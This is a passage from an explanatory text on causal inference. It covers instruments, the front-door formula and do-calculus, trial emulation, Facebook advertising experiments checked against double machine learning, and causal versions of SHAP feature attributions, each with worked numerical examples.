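An instrument is a variable Z that changes who gets the treatment X, affects the outcome Y only through X, and shares no causes with Y. Whether a doctor happens to favour hormones might serve as one if patients do not choose their doctors for reasons related to their health. For an instrument with two values, the effect of X on Y is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

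The numerator is the instrument's effect on the outcome, and the denominator is its effect on treatment. If treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount β, the numerator is β times the denominator, because the hidden confounders are equally common at both values of Z, so the ratio equals β.

Assignment in a randomized trial is the clearest example, because it is decided by chance. In the Women's Health Initiative, 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them, and about a tenth of the placebo group started hormones through their own doctors. If assignment changed hormone use by about 50 percentage points, the difference of 6 heart disease cases a year per 10,000 women becomes 6 / 0.5 = 12 per 10,000 among women whose use depended on the assignment. This figure is rough because many women took the tablets for a while before stopping, so assignment could have affected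 their hearts even after they stopped.

Outside a trial, nobody can confirm from the data that Z is linked to the outcome only through hormone use, and a small violation can cause a large error in the estimated effect. Suppose that doctors who favour hormones raise use from 30% to 40% of their patients, and that these patients' risk of heart disease is 0.1 percentage points lower because their doctors also treat blood pressure better. Dividing that difference in risk by the 0.1 difference in hormone use gives an error of one percentage point, three times the yearly risk in the trial's placebo group.

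When the effect differs between people, the formula gives the average effect only among those whose treatment the instrument changed, provided the instrument never changes anyone's treatment in the opposite direction. Women who would take hormones whatever their doctor thought do not contribute to the estimate.

### The front-door formula

Sometimes the analyst can measure how a treatment works even though nobody recorded why people chose it. Suppose that hormones affect the heart only by making blood clot more easily, and that a blood test detects this. Wealth, which nobody records, affects who takes hormones and who gets heart disease, but has no effect on clotting except through hormones. These invented figures are what the analyst would see:

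| | Share of all women | Get heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones, clotting raised | 45% | 9% |
| Hormones, clotting normal | 5% | 4% |
| No hormones, clotting raised | 5% | 15% |
| No hormones, clotting normal | 45% | 10% |

Overall, 8.5% of the users and 10.5% of the non-users get heart disease, so hormones look protective. Clotting is raised in 90% of users and 10% of non-users, and nothing confounds that comparison. Among users and non-users alike, heart disease is 5 percentage points more common in people with raised clotting. Wealth does not bias these comparisons, because it is connected to clotting only through hormone use, which each comparison holds fixed. Hormones therefore raise the risk of heart disease by (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4 percentage points.

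Pearl's front-door formula does the same calculation for any mediator M that meets these conditions:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The inner sum is the adjustment formula for the effect of M on Y, adjusting for treatment. The outer sum weights the result for each value of M by how often treatment x leads to that value. In the example, the full formula gives 11.5% if every woman takes hormones and 7.5% if none does.

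The front-door calculation works only if M carries the whole effect of X on Y and no unrecorded variable affects both M and either X or Y. These conditions are hard to meet for hormone therapy. An analyst in the 1990s might have picked cholesterol as the mediator. In the trial, the tablets improved women's cholesterol levels, but heart disease did not fall. Hormones must also affect the heart in some other way, so a front-door calculation through cholesterol would have predicted a benefit.

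### When no formula exists

The back-door and front-door formulas are two cases of a general method, Pearl's do-calculus. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains "do", with the aim of reaching one that contains only observed quantities. Each rule applies if the causal graph, with some arrows deleted, has no open path between Z and Y once X and W are held fixed:

- P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X. An irrelevant observation can be dropped.
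- P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), after deleting the arrows into X and out of Z. An action can be replaced by an observation.
- P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X and into those parts of Z that do not affect W. An irrelevant action can be dropped.

Deriving the adjustment formula takes two steps. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). If Z is a measured confounder, acting on X does not change it, so the third rule of do-calculus turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Once Z is held fixed, no back-door path is open, so the second rule turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z).

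In 2006, Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved that do-calculus is complete, as did Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. This means that if its rules cannot derive an effect from a given graph, that graph and the data do not determine the effect. The simplest such graph has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both, as in the healthy-user account.

The instrument's graph is another. The ratio formula works only because it adds an assumption that the graph does not contain, such as treatment having the same effect on everyone. An analyst can therefore still make progress by adding assumptions, and completeness shows when they must be doing so.

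### How often imitation trials agree with real ones

Hernán and colleagues' approach has become a standard method called target trial emulation, which Hansford and colleagues describe in two steps. Researchers first write down the randomized trial that would answer their question, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, and when follow-up would begin. They then match each part to the records they have and adjust for confounders. Each person must qualify, join a treatment group, and start follow-up at the same moment, as in a real trial.

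Ignoring this can make an ineffective treatment look beneficial. Suppose researchers follow lung cancer patients from diagnosis, and put anyone who has an operation within six months in the surgery group. Patients who die while waiting for surgery then count as deaths without it, while everyone in the surgery group has, by definition, survived until the operation. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. An analysis that used the same data to imitate a trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with the result of the actual trial. They also cite a review of 200 observational studies of drugs, which found at least one avoidable flaw of this general kind in more than three-quarters of them.

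The largest test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, which used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials of drugs. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. In the table, an estimate agrees with a trial if it fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

| | Correlation with the trials' results | Estimates that agree |
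|---|---|---|
| All 32 trials | 0.82 | 66% |
| 16 that the data could imitate closely | 0.93 | 88% |
| 16 that they could not | 0.53 | 50% |

The researchers separated close imitations from loose ones after seeing the results, which may have made the close ones appear to agree with the trials better than they do. But a follow-up by Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2024) supports the distinction. Three differences in design explained most of the variation in agreement: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data miss it; trials that made patients stop their existing medication; and drugs that take a long time to work, which patients in ordinary care often give up too soon. Some of these disagreements arise without an error in either study, because a trial and a study of insurance data can measure the effects of different things.

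These were favourable conditions for observational research. The drugs had clear starting dates, and many of the comparisons were between two drugs for the same illness, whose users resemble each other more than they resemble non-users. Researchers could also compare each imitation with its trial to see whether it had succeeded. An analyst without a trial would know that the design was sound but would still have to assume that no important confounder was missing. Estimates that relied on this assumption were much less accurate in advertising, where Facebook had thousands of recorded features and hundreds of experiments to check the estimates against.

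## Advertising on Facebook: 663 experiments against models with 5,000 features

An advertiser wants to know how many of its sales would not have happened without its ads. Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't gives a poor answer, because Facebook chooses who sees it, partly by predicting who will buy. But Facebook records thousands of facts about each user. If those records covered everything that affects both who sees an ad and who buys, a strong enough model could remove the confounding. Facebook also runs randomized trials of ads, so researchers could check whether this works.

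### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a goal (such as purchases), an audience and an ad. Each time a user's page has room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among advertisers. According to *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), the winner depends on each advertiser's bid, Facebook's estimate of the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality, judged partly by how often people hide it.

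People who see the ad differ from those who don't. They spend more time on Facebook, and people who are more active online also tend to buy more online. Facebook has usually predicted that they are more likely to buy, and it updates that prediction throughout the campaign. Both differences would make viewers buy more than non-viewers even if the ad had no effect.

In a trial, Facebook randomly assigns each person in the advertiser's audience to a test group, whose members may see the ad, or a control group, whose members never do. The ad still enters auctions for people in the control group. When it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up, the ad they would have seen without the campaign.

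In the typical trial, 90% of people were in the test group, and 77% of those saw the ad at least once. The instrument formula from the hormone trial, which here divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the share of the test group who saw the ad, gives the average effect on viewers. Advertisers usually express the result as a lift:

lift = (viewers' conversion rate − the rate they would have had without the ad) / the rate they would have had without the ad

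A conversion is whatever action the advertiser is counting, such as a purchase.

These trials are a sound benchmark. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, 2025) examined 3,204 of them and found no meaningful imbalance between the audiences. (Meta is Facebook's parent company.) The paper did find a clear imbalance in 181,890 A/B tests, which compare two ads without a control group. The delivery system may send each ad to different kinds of people, so the ad that does better may have had a better audience.

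### Double machine learning

Gordon and colleagues imitated an advertiser who had not run a trial. They set aside each control group and compared viewers with non-viewers inside the test group, using the recorded features to adjust for differences between them. Their main method was double machine learning, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) developed in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. The simplest version assumes a partly linear model:

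Y = θX + g(Z) + ε

X = m(Z) + V

Here X is the treatment, θ is its effect on the outcome Y, and Z stands for the covariates. The functions g and m can have any shape, and nobody knows them in advance. The leftover terms ε and V average zero whatever the covariates are, and ε also averages zero whatever the treatment is. Taking the average of the first equation for a given Z, and subtracting it from the original, removes g:

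Y − E[Y | Z] = θ (X − E[X | Z]) + ε

The two conditional means are ordinary predictions, which machine learning is good at. The method goes as follows:

1. Split the data at random into several parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the rest, train one model to predict Y from Z and another to predict X from Z.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside, and subtract each prediction from the actual value to get a residual.
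4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then relate the outcome residuals to the treatment residuals:

θ̂ = Σ (X − X̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (X − X̂)²

The treatment residual is the part of the treatment that the covariates do not explain. If the covariates include every confounder, this part is unrelated to the outcomes people would have had without the treatment, so any association between it and the outcome residual is due to the treatment.

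The second prediction matters because learners make systematic errors. Most of them use regularization, which pulls predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. Suppose Z measures how active a person is online, X = Z + V and Y = Z + ε. The variables Z, V and ε are independent with variance 1. The treatment has no effect, so θ is zero. Suppose also that every prediction is 10% too close to the average.

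| Method | Estimated effect (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| Relate Y to X without adjusting | 0.50 |
| Subtract the predicted effect of Z from Y, then relate the rest to X | 0.05 |
| Double machine learning | 0.01 |

In the second row, the estimate includes the full 10% error. With double machine learning, bias arises only where both predictions are wrong, so it is proportional to the product of the two errors, 0.1 × 0.1.

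Sample splitting deals with a different problem. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its own training cases, so its residuals for those cases are misleading. A model that had memorized them would leave no residuals at all. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 200 possible instruments, of which only six carried any information. The true effect was zero. When boosted trees, a popular learner, made predictions for their own training cases, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With sample splitting, the average was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

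The method requires the learners' errors to shrink fast enough as data accumulate. A common benchmark is for them to at least halve each time the dataset grows sixteenfold, and no known learner can guarantee this for arbitrary functions of many variables. Ahrens and colleagues also found that reasonable choices of learner can produce substantially different estimates.

Double machine learning also needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding, as in the kidney stone example. Suppose an unrecorded variable U, also with variance 1, adds to both X and Y in the example above. Without adjustment, the estimated effect would be 0.67. With perfect predictions of X and Y from Z, it would be 0.50, because U is still in both residuals.

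Gordon and colleagues' second method was matching on the propensity score, which here is a person's probability of seeing the ad given their features. They estimated this probability with a neural network, sorted people into 100 bands by score, and compared viewers with non-viewers inside each band. They then averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of viewers. If the features include every confounder, people with the same score differ only by chance in whether they saw the ad.

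### Estimates against trials

The study covered 663 trials that American advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020, each with at least a million people in the test group. The median trial lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million people. Most trials measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 results.

The researchers had more than 5,000 features for each person, including age, gender, number of friends, recent ad clicks, interests such as cooking or sport, and whether the person had recently converted with the same advertiser. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely the person was to convert, which directly affects who wins the auction. Few advertisers have data this detailed.

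The table shows the median lift by each method. The researchers grouped outcomes by how close they are to a sale:

| Outcome | Trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose a campaign's viewers would have made 1,000 purchases without the ad, and each purchase earns the advertiser $50. A lift of 5% means 50 extra purchases, worth $2,500, while a lift of 24% means 240, worth $12,000. If the campaign cost $5,000, the trial would show a loss of $2,500 and double machine learning would show a profit of $7,000.

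The medians understate the errors for individual campaigns, because some estimates were far too low and others far too high. The typical gap between the double machine learning estimate and the trial result was 115 percentage points for early outcomes, 103 for middle ones and 57 for late ones. The difference from the trial was statistically significant in 75% of cases for double machine learning and 89% for matching.

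The trials are noisy too, so some disagreements about single campaigns are due to chance. Only three-quarters of the trials were large enough to have a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift, and the median lift for late outcomes was only 5%. But chance would not explain why one method's median is nearly five times the other's.

Double machine learning came closer to the trial than an unadjusted comparison in about four cases out of five, and removed at least half of the error in more than half of cases. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when few people would have converted without the ad, which leaves less room for confounding. Even in these conditions, the average error was large.

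### What Facebook did not record

Gordon and colleagues conclude that the problem lay more in the data than in the models. Overlap was probably not the main difficulty, because some of the variation in who sees an ad is close to random. For example, one of two similar people may see an ad and the other may not because one scrolled further down the page, or because the advertiser's daily budget had run out.

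The researchers lacked most of the information used in each auction. Facebook decides at each auction whether to show an ad, using features that it keeps updating. The researchers had mostly a snapshot from the Sunday before the campaign began, along with Facebook's estimate, at the first auction that considered a person, of how likely that person was to convert. Suppose someone starts looking for running shoes ten days into a campaign. The delivery system may detect this and show them more shoe ads, but they are more likely to buy shoes with or without the ads. This new interest is missing from the Sunday snapshot, so it acts like U in the example above.

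To adjust properly, an analyst would need the features that determined whether the ad entered each auction, won it, and then appeared on the screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each involving hundreds of pieces of data, and platforms do not usually keep all of that data. The researchers doubt that any platform could justify the cost of keeping it when it can run trials instead.

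Their diagnosis is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the missing records. The best support comes from a 2021 study that they cite, in which Tunuguntla built his own system for bidding on ads and recorded every bid. An observational method using those records recovered the effect that a trial had found. (Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked for Facebook three hours a week to get access to the data, and Moakler works for Meta.)

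The drug studies in RCT-DUPLICATE came much closer to the results of their trials with far less data about each person, but no system was continually predicting which patients would do well and giving them the drug. Facebook's delivery system is designed to find people who are likely to buy. The number of recorded features is a poor guide to whether they include the ones that determined who was treated.

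### Training on the results of experiments

In a later paper, *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, the same researchers (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) trained a model to predict the result that a trial would have given. Each training case was a whole campaign, and the label was the number of extra conversions per dollar measured in its trial. They had 2,226 such results from the same period as the earlier study. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

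Some features were settings chosen before the campaign, such as the budget and the target audience. Others were known only afterward, such as the conversion rate in the test group. The most useful feature was the last-click count, which is the number of conversions that follow a click on the ad within a certain time, usually seven days. Many advertisers treat this count as the ad's effect, although some of the people counted would have bought anyway.

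The researchers measured accuracy by R² on campaigns left out of training. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average effect every time.

| Prediction based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click count per dollar, with no model | 0.19 |
| Model with settings chosen in advance | 0.35 |
| Model with those and the test group's conversion rate | 0.46 |
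| Model with those and the seven-day last-click count | 0.85 |
| Model with all features | 0.88 |

The last-click count is confounded, yet adding it nearly doubled the model's R². This is possible because the labels come from experiments. Let τ be a campaign's true effect and τ̂ the trial's estimate, which equals τ plus random error. A model trained with squared loss estimates the conditional mean of its label given the features F. If the random error averages zero whatever the features are, then

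E[τ̂ | F] = E[τ | F]

The model is still only predicting, but it predicts an effect. Its features only have to be associated with that effect in a way that also holds for new campaigns, and they do not have to cause it or be free of confounding.

On average, last-click counts were 1.33 times the true number of extra conversions, and the ratio varied from about 1.2 in online retail to 2.0 in travel. But campaigns with higher counts generally had larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The model could learn from the trials how much to discount the count for each type of campaign.

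The test group's results contribute to both the features and the label, so the two share some random error. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers expect the problem to be small because a typical trial includes millions of people.

The approach needs many experiments. With 50 training results R² was 0.37, with 400 it was 0.72 and with 1,600 it was 0.81. It also relies on new campaigns resembling the old ones. Accuracy fell to 0.72 for advertisers that were not in the training data, although the last-click count managed only 0.17 for them. In further tests, the researchers compared a model trained on one type of campaign with a model trained only on other types:

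| Campaigns to predict | Trained on the same type | Trained on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2020 (trained on 2019) | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The result for small advertisers is based on only 55 cases. The drop between years is more worrying, because all the trials began between November 2019 and March 2020, so the two "years" are only weeks or months apart. The 2019 campaigns ran around the Christmas shopping season, which may explain some of the drop. A platform that used such a model would have to keep running new trials.

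The model also does not show what would happen if an advertiser changed one of the features. For instance, if advertisers started designing ads to attract clicks, last-click counts could rise without more sales, and the model would overestimate the ads' effects until it was retrained on new trials.

*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon combines trials, which are unbiased but noisy, with models trained on observational data, which are precise but may be biased.

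### Good decisions from wrong estimates

An advertiser may not need an accurate estimate of an ad's effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that deciding whether to show an ad only requires knowing whether its effect is large enough to cover its cost. If the ad needs an effect of at least 1 percentage point and the true effect is 2, an estimate of 8 still leads to the right decision.

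A biased estimate can even be a better guide than an unbiased one, because experiments are expensive and therefore often small. In this example the estimates are normally distributed:

| Estimate of a true effect of 2 points | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of wrongly rejecting the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, unbiased | 2 | 2 | 31% |
| Large observational dataset, slightly too low | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2% |
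| Large observational dataset, much too low | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% |
| Large observational dataset, much too high | 5 | 0.25 | Almost 0% |

In the last row, the bias helps only because the ad is worth showing. If the same 3-point bias applied to an ad with no effect, the average estimate would be 3 points, and the advertiser would almost always buy it.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also argue that a model of outcomes can be good enough for choosing whom to target. They used a public dataset of about 14 million people from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown ads to a random 85% of them. One model predicted the effect of the ad on each person. The other, trained on less than a sixth as much data, predicted only how likely each person was to convert without the ad. The second model was better at identifying the people the ad affected most.

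This can happen when the people most likely to buy are also the most responsive to ads, because predicting purchases is much easier than estimating small effects. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) gives the example of two people whose chances of buying without the ad are 20% and 10%. If the ad raises the log odds of buying by 0.5 for both, the effects are about 9.2 and 5.5 percentage points, so they differ by only 3.7 points while the baselines differ by 10. An effect estimate also has about four times the variance of a baseline estimate from an untreated sample of the same size. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) similarly points out that confounding can improve a ranking if the people with the largest effects also have the most inflated estimates.

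The argument fails when outcomes are a poor guide to effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost mention offers meant to stop customers from leaving, where the customers most likely to leave are not necessarily the ones an offer would persuade to stay. Ranking pneumonia patients by their recorded risk failed for the same reason.

Gordon and colleagues tested the argument on advertising budgets in their 2026 study. They called a campaign a success if its extra conversions per dollar exceeded a threshold, which they varied from half to one and a half times the median for similar campaigns. Decisions based on the random forest would differ from those based on the trial in 8–12% of campaigns, and decisions based on last-click counts would differ in 12–20%.

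This partly supports Fernández-Loría and Provost. An advertiser relying on last-click counts would have made the same decision as one relying on the trial at least 80% of the time, even though the R² was only 0.19, compared with 0.88. But because the counts are too high on average, they often labelled failed campaigns as successes and rarely did the opposite, so an advertiser who used them for years would keep paying for ads that don't work.

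The researchers did not repeat this comparison for double machine learning. That method would probably also approve too many campaigns, since it overestimated the typical lift by even more than last-click counts overstated conversions. An advertiser could correct for a known bias by raising the threshold, but would need trials to measure it. Fernández-Loría and Provost likewise recommend using randomized experiments to evaluate targeting rules, including those based on non-causal models. Testing a rule this way usually takes far less data than training a model to estimate the effect on each person.

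## A two-variable model: what a feature attribution measures

The random forest in the advertising study relied mainly on last-click counts. People who use complex models often want to know how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a feature attribution gives them one number per feature. The best-known attribution tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

SHAP applies an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings when they join. The credit depends on the order, so a member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. The value function v(S) is the output when the analyst knows only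 the features in the set S. With n features, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. According to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020), no other method has this property along with three more: a feature that never changes v gets zero, features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit, and a weighted sum of two value functions gets the same weighted sum of their attributions. These guarantees hold for any v, but the analyst has to choose v. That includes deciding how to fill in absent features, since a trained model usually needs a number for every feature.

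### Filling in the absent features

Suppose a model has two features and its output is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂, so it does not use x₁. Both features have a mean of 0, and they are correlated, with X₂ averaging 0.5x₁ among cases with a given x₁. In the case we want to explain, both features equal 1, so the prediction is 2, compared with an average prediction of 0.

With two features there are only two orders, so

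φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

With no features known, v(∅) is the average prediction, 0. When x₂ is known, the output is 2 whatever x₁ is, so v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are both 2. The attributions are therefore φ₁ = v({1})/2 and φ₂ = 2 − v({1})/2. The value of v({1}) depends on which values the analyst decides X₂ might take when only x₁ = 1 is known.

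| Where the values of X₂ come from | Mean of X₂ | v({1}) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (marginal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cases with x₁ = 1 (conditional) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| do(x₁ = 1), if X₁ causes X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| do(x₁ = 1), if X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| do(x₁ = 1), if a hidden common cause affects both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. As in the coin table, the last three rows differ only in the causal graph, which the analyst has to get from a source other than the model or the data.

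This example comes from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), which uses letters instead of numbers and suggests what the variables could be. If X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature and the model predicts bike rentals, then X₁ causes X₂, because summer makes the days warmer. If instead X₁ is the temperature, X₂ is the season and the model predicts hotel occupancy, the causal version gives x₁ nothing, because heating the air would not change the season. The conditional version still gives it 0.5, because warm days tend to fall in the busy season.

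### Changing the model's inputs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version. Because that is difficult to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version, which is exact if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should have been defined using the marginal version.

They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number that somebody enters into the model. Entering a different number for x₁ does not change the number entered for x₂, even if the two features affect each other in the world. An intervention on the inputs in S therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution:

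E[f | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal version. Calculating it requires no causal graph of the world, because the only causal fact it uses is that a model's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues show how the conditional version can go wrong, using a model that outputs x₁. The features x₁ and x₂ come from the same coin flip, so they are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives x₂ an attribution of 0.25, although the model ignores x₂.

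People often call the marginal version "interventional" SHAP, which is easy to misread because the intervention changes only the model's inputs, not anything in the world. In the bike example, this version calculates what the model would output if somebody entered "summer" and drew the temperature from the whole year.

This can produce impossible cases. In Frye and colleagues' example from census data, the marginal version could combine "never married" with "husband". The training data contain no such people, so training does not determine the model's output for them. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Models that output 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions for every real case. When both features are 1, their marginal attributions are 2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. The conditional attributions are 1 and 1 for all three.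 The marginal attributions correctly describe each function, but which function the analyst ends up with may depend on arbitrary details of training.

Heskes and colleagues object that the marginal version misses indirect effects. For example, it explains predicted bike rentals identically for a 13 °C day in autumn and a 13 °C day in winter, although 13 °C is unusually warm for winter. They instead fill in the absent features from the distribution they would have if an action in the world set the known ones. They also split each attribution into a direct part, from the feature's own value as a model input, and an indirect part, from the change it causes in other features. If X₁ causes X₂, the 0.5 for x₁ is entirely indirect.

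Frye and colleagues average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂, the only such order starts with x₁, which gives attributions of 1 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. They tested this on a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small attribution under the usual average over all orders. When they put age, sex, race and native country before the other features, sex had the largest attribution, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

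The drawback is that the result can change when the analyst adds a causal arrow between features that don't influence each other. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets an attribution of ¼ by symmetry. If the analyst declares that X₁ comes before X₂, the attribution of X₁ becomes 0 and that of X₂ becomes ½, even though X₁ still has no influence on X₂.

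The disagreement is largely about which question to answer. A bank that wants to know whether its software uses an applicant's sex needs the marginal version. If it wants to know whether being a woman lowers the predicted income, including through occupation and hours worked, it needs a causal graph.

### From the model's output to the outcome

Even the attributions that use a causal graph describe the model's output, which can change when the outcome does not. Suppose Y is the severity of an infection, X₂ is the patient's temperature and X₁ is the reading on an unreliable thermometer. The infection raises the temperature, which raises the reading. With suitable units, the best prediction of severity is again 2x₂. A cold bath would lower the temperature and therefore the prediction, but the infection would be just as severe.

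Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values, which attribute the outcome itself. Their value function is v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]. In the two-variable example, this gives the following attributions for x₁ and x₂:

| Causal graph | Model's output, with causes in the world | Outcome (do-Shapley) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
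| X₁ ← X₂ → Y | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| X₁ ← X₂ ← Y | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

If the variables are normally distributed and the relationships are linear, all three graphs can produce the same data on X₁, X₂ and Y, so the best predictive model is the same for all three. In the last row, the do-Shapley values add up to zero although the model predicts 2, because neither feature affects the outcome.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a model of salaries in which age affects education, and education affects seniority. To find v({education}), the marginal version draws age and seniority from all employees, ignoring education's effect on seniority. The conditional version draws both from employees with the same education, so the distribution of ages changes with education even though education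 does not affect age. The do-Shapley version lets seniority respond to education and keeps the distribution of ages unchanged.

The method needs the causal graph, and the graph and data must together identify the effect of setting each combination of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, too many to derive a separate adjustment formula for each, so Parafita and colleagues train one structural causal model that matches the graph and the observational data, then simulate the actions in it. This gives correct answers for identifiable effects if the graph is right and the model has learned the data distribution. Features that don't cause the outcome, even indirectly, get an attribution of zero and can be left out. Even so, the time needed for an exact answer generally grows exponentially with the number of features, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*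 (2026).

### When a response curve is a causal effect

The marginal version has an older relative called the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. It shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. For each value of that feature, the analyst puts the value into every case in the data, leaves the other features as they were, and averages the outputs. If C stands for the other features, the curve is

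g(x) = Σ_c f(x, c) P(c)

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is the back-door adjustment formula if f(x, c) equals E[Y | x, c]. The curve then gives the effect of X on the real outcome, E[Y | do(X = x)], if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion and there is overlap. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, adds that explaining the model's output doesn't require assuming there is no unmeasured confounding, because only the inputs affect that output. The assumption is necessary for the real outcome.

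In the chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, the curve for x₂ has a slope of 2, which is the true effect of X₂. The curve for x₁ is flat, although raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit on average. The criterion fails for x₁ because X₂ is an effect of X₁.

Every feature's curve shows its total effect if no feature affects another, the outcome affects no feature, and no unrecorded variable affects both a feature and the outcome. If the model has also learned the true conditional mean, marginal SHAP and do-Shapley give the same attributions. The features can still be correlated through a hidden common cause that affects the outcome only through them. An experiment that set every feature at random would meet these conditions, but ordinary records with many features rarely do.

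Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that adjusting for those features removes all the confounding. Under these assumptions, results from three kinds of machine-learning model suggested that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop sharply. Zhao and Hastie did not conclude that pollution caused the drop, because some confounding could remain.

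The same data show how a curve can slope in the opposite direction to a feature's total effect. Homes further from the main employment centres were generally worth more. But with the other features held fixed, the model's predicted price fell with distance, at least close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that living near the centre is convenient but also comes with things that lower prices, such as crime. The curve excludes these indirect effects, so at best it shows the direct effect of distance.

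The model also has to be accurate. In data on 398 cars, with the other features fixed, slower acceleration went with better fuel economy under some learning algorithms and worse under others. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, which a randomized trial or a carefully designed observational study can then test.

### Whether a feature could have been a cause

An attribution is supposed to explain one case, but an interventional value function averages over how everyone would respond to an action. Suppose half of people are smiling in their photographs, smiling opens the mouths of half of all people, and nobody's mouth is open otherwise. A classifier detects open mouths perfectly. In one photograph, a person is smiling with their mouth closed.

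On average, 25% of mouths are open, and if everyone smiled it would be 50%. When the smile comes first in the order, it gets credit for 25 percentage points. When it comes second, the closed mouth has already settled the output, so the smile gets no credit. Averaging the two orders gives the smile an attribution of +12.5 points towards "open". But this person's mouth must be one that stays closed when they smile, and it would also have been closed if they had not been smiling.

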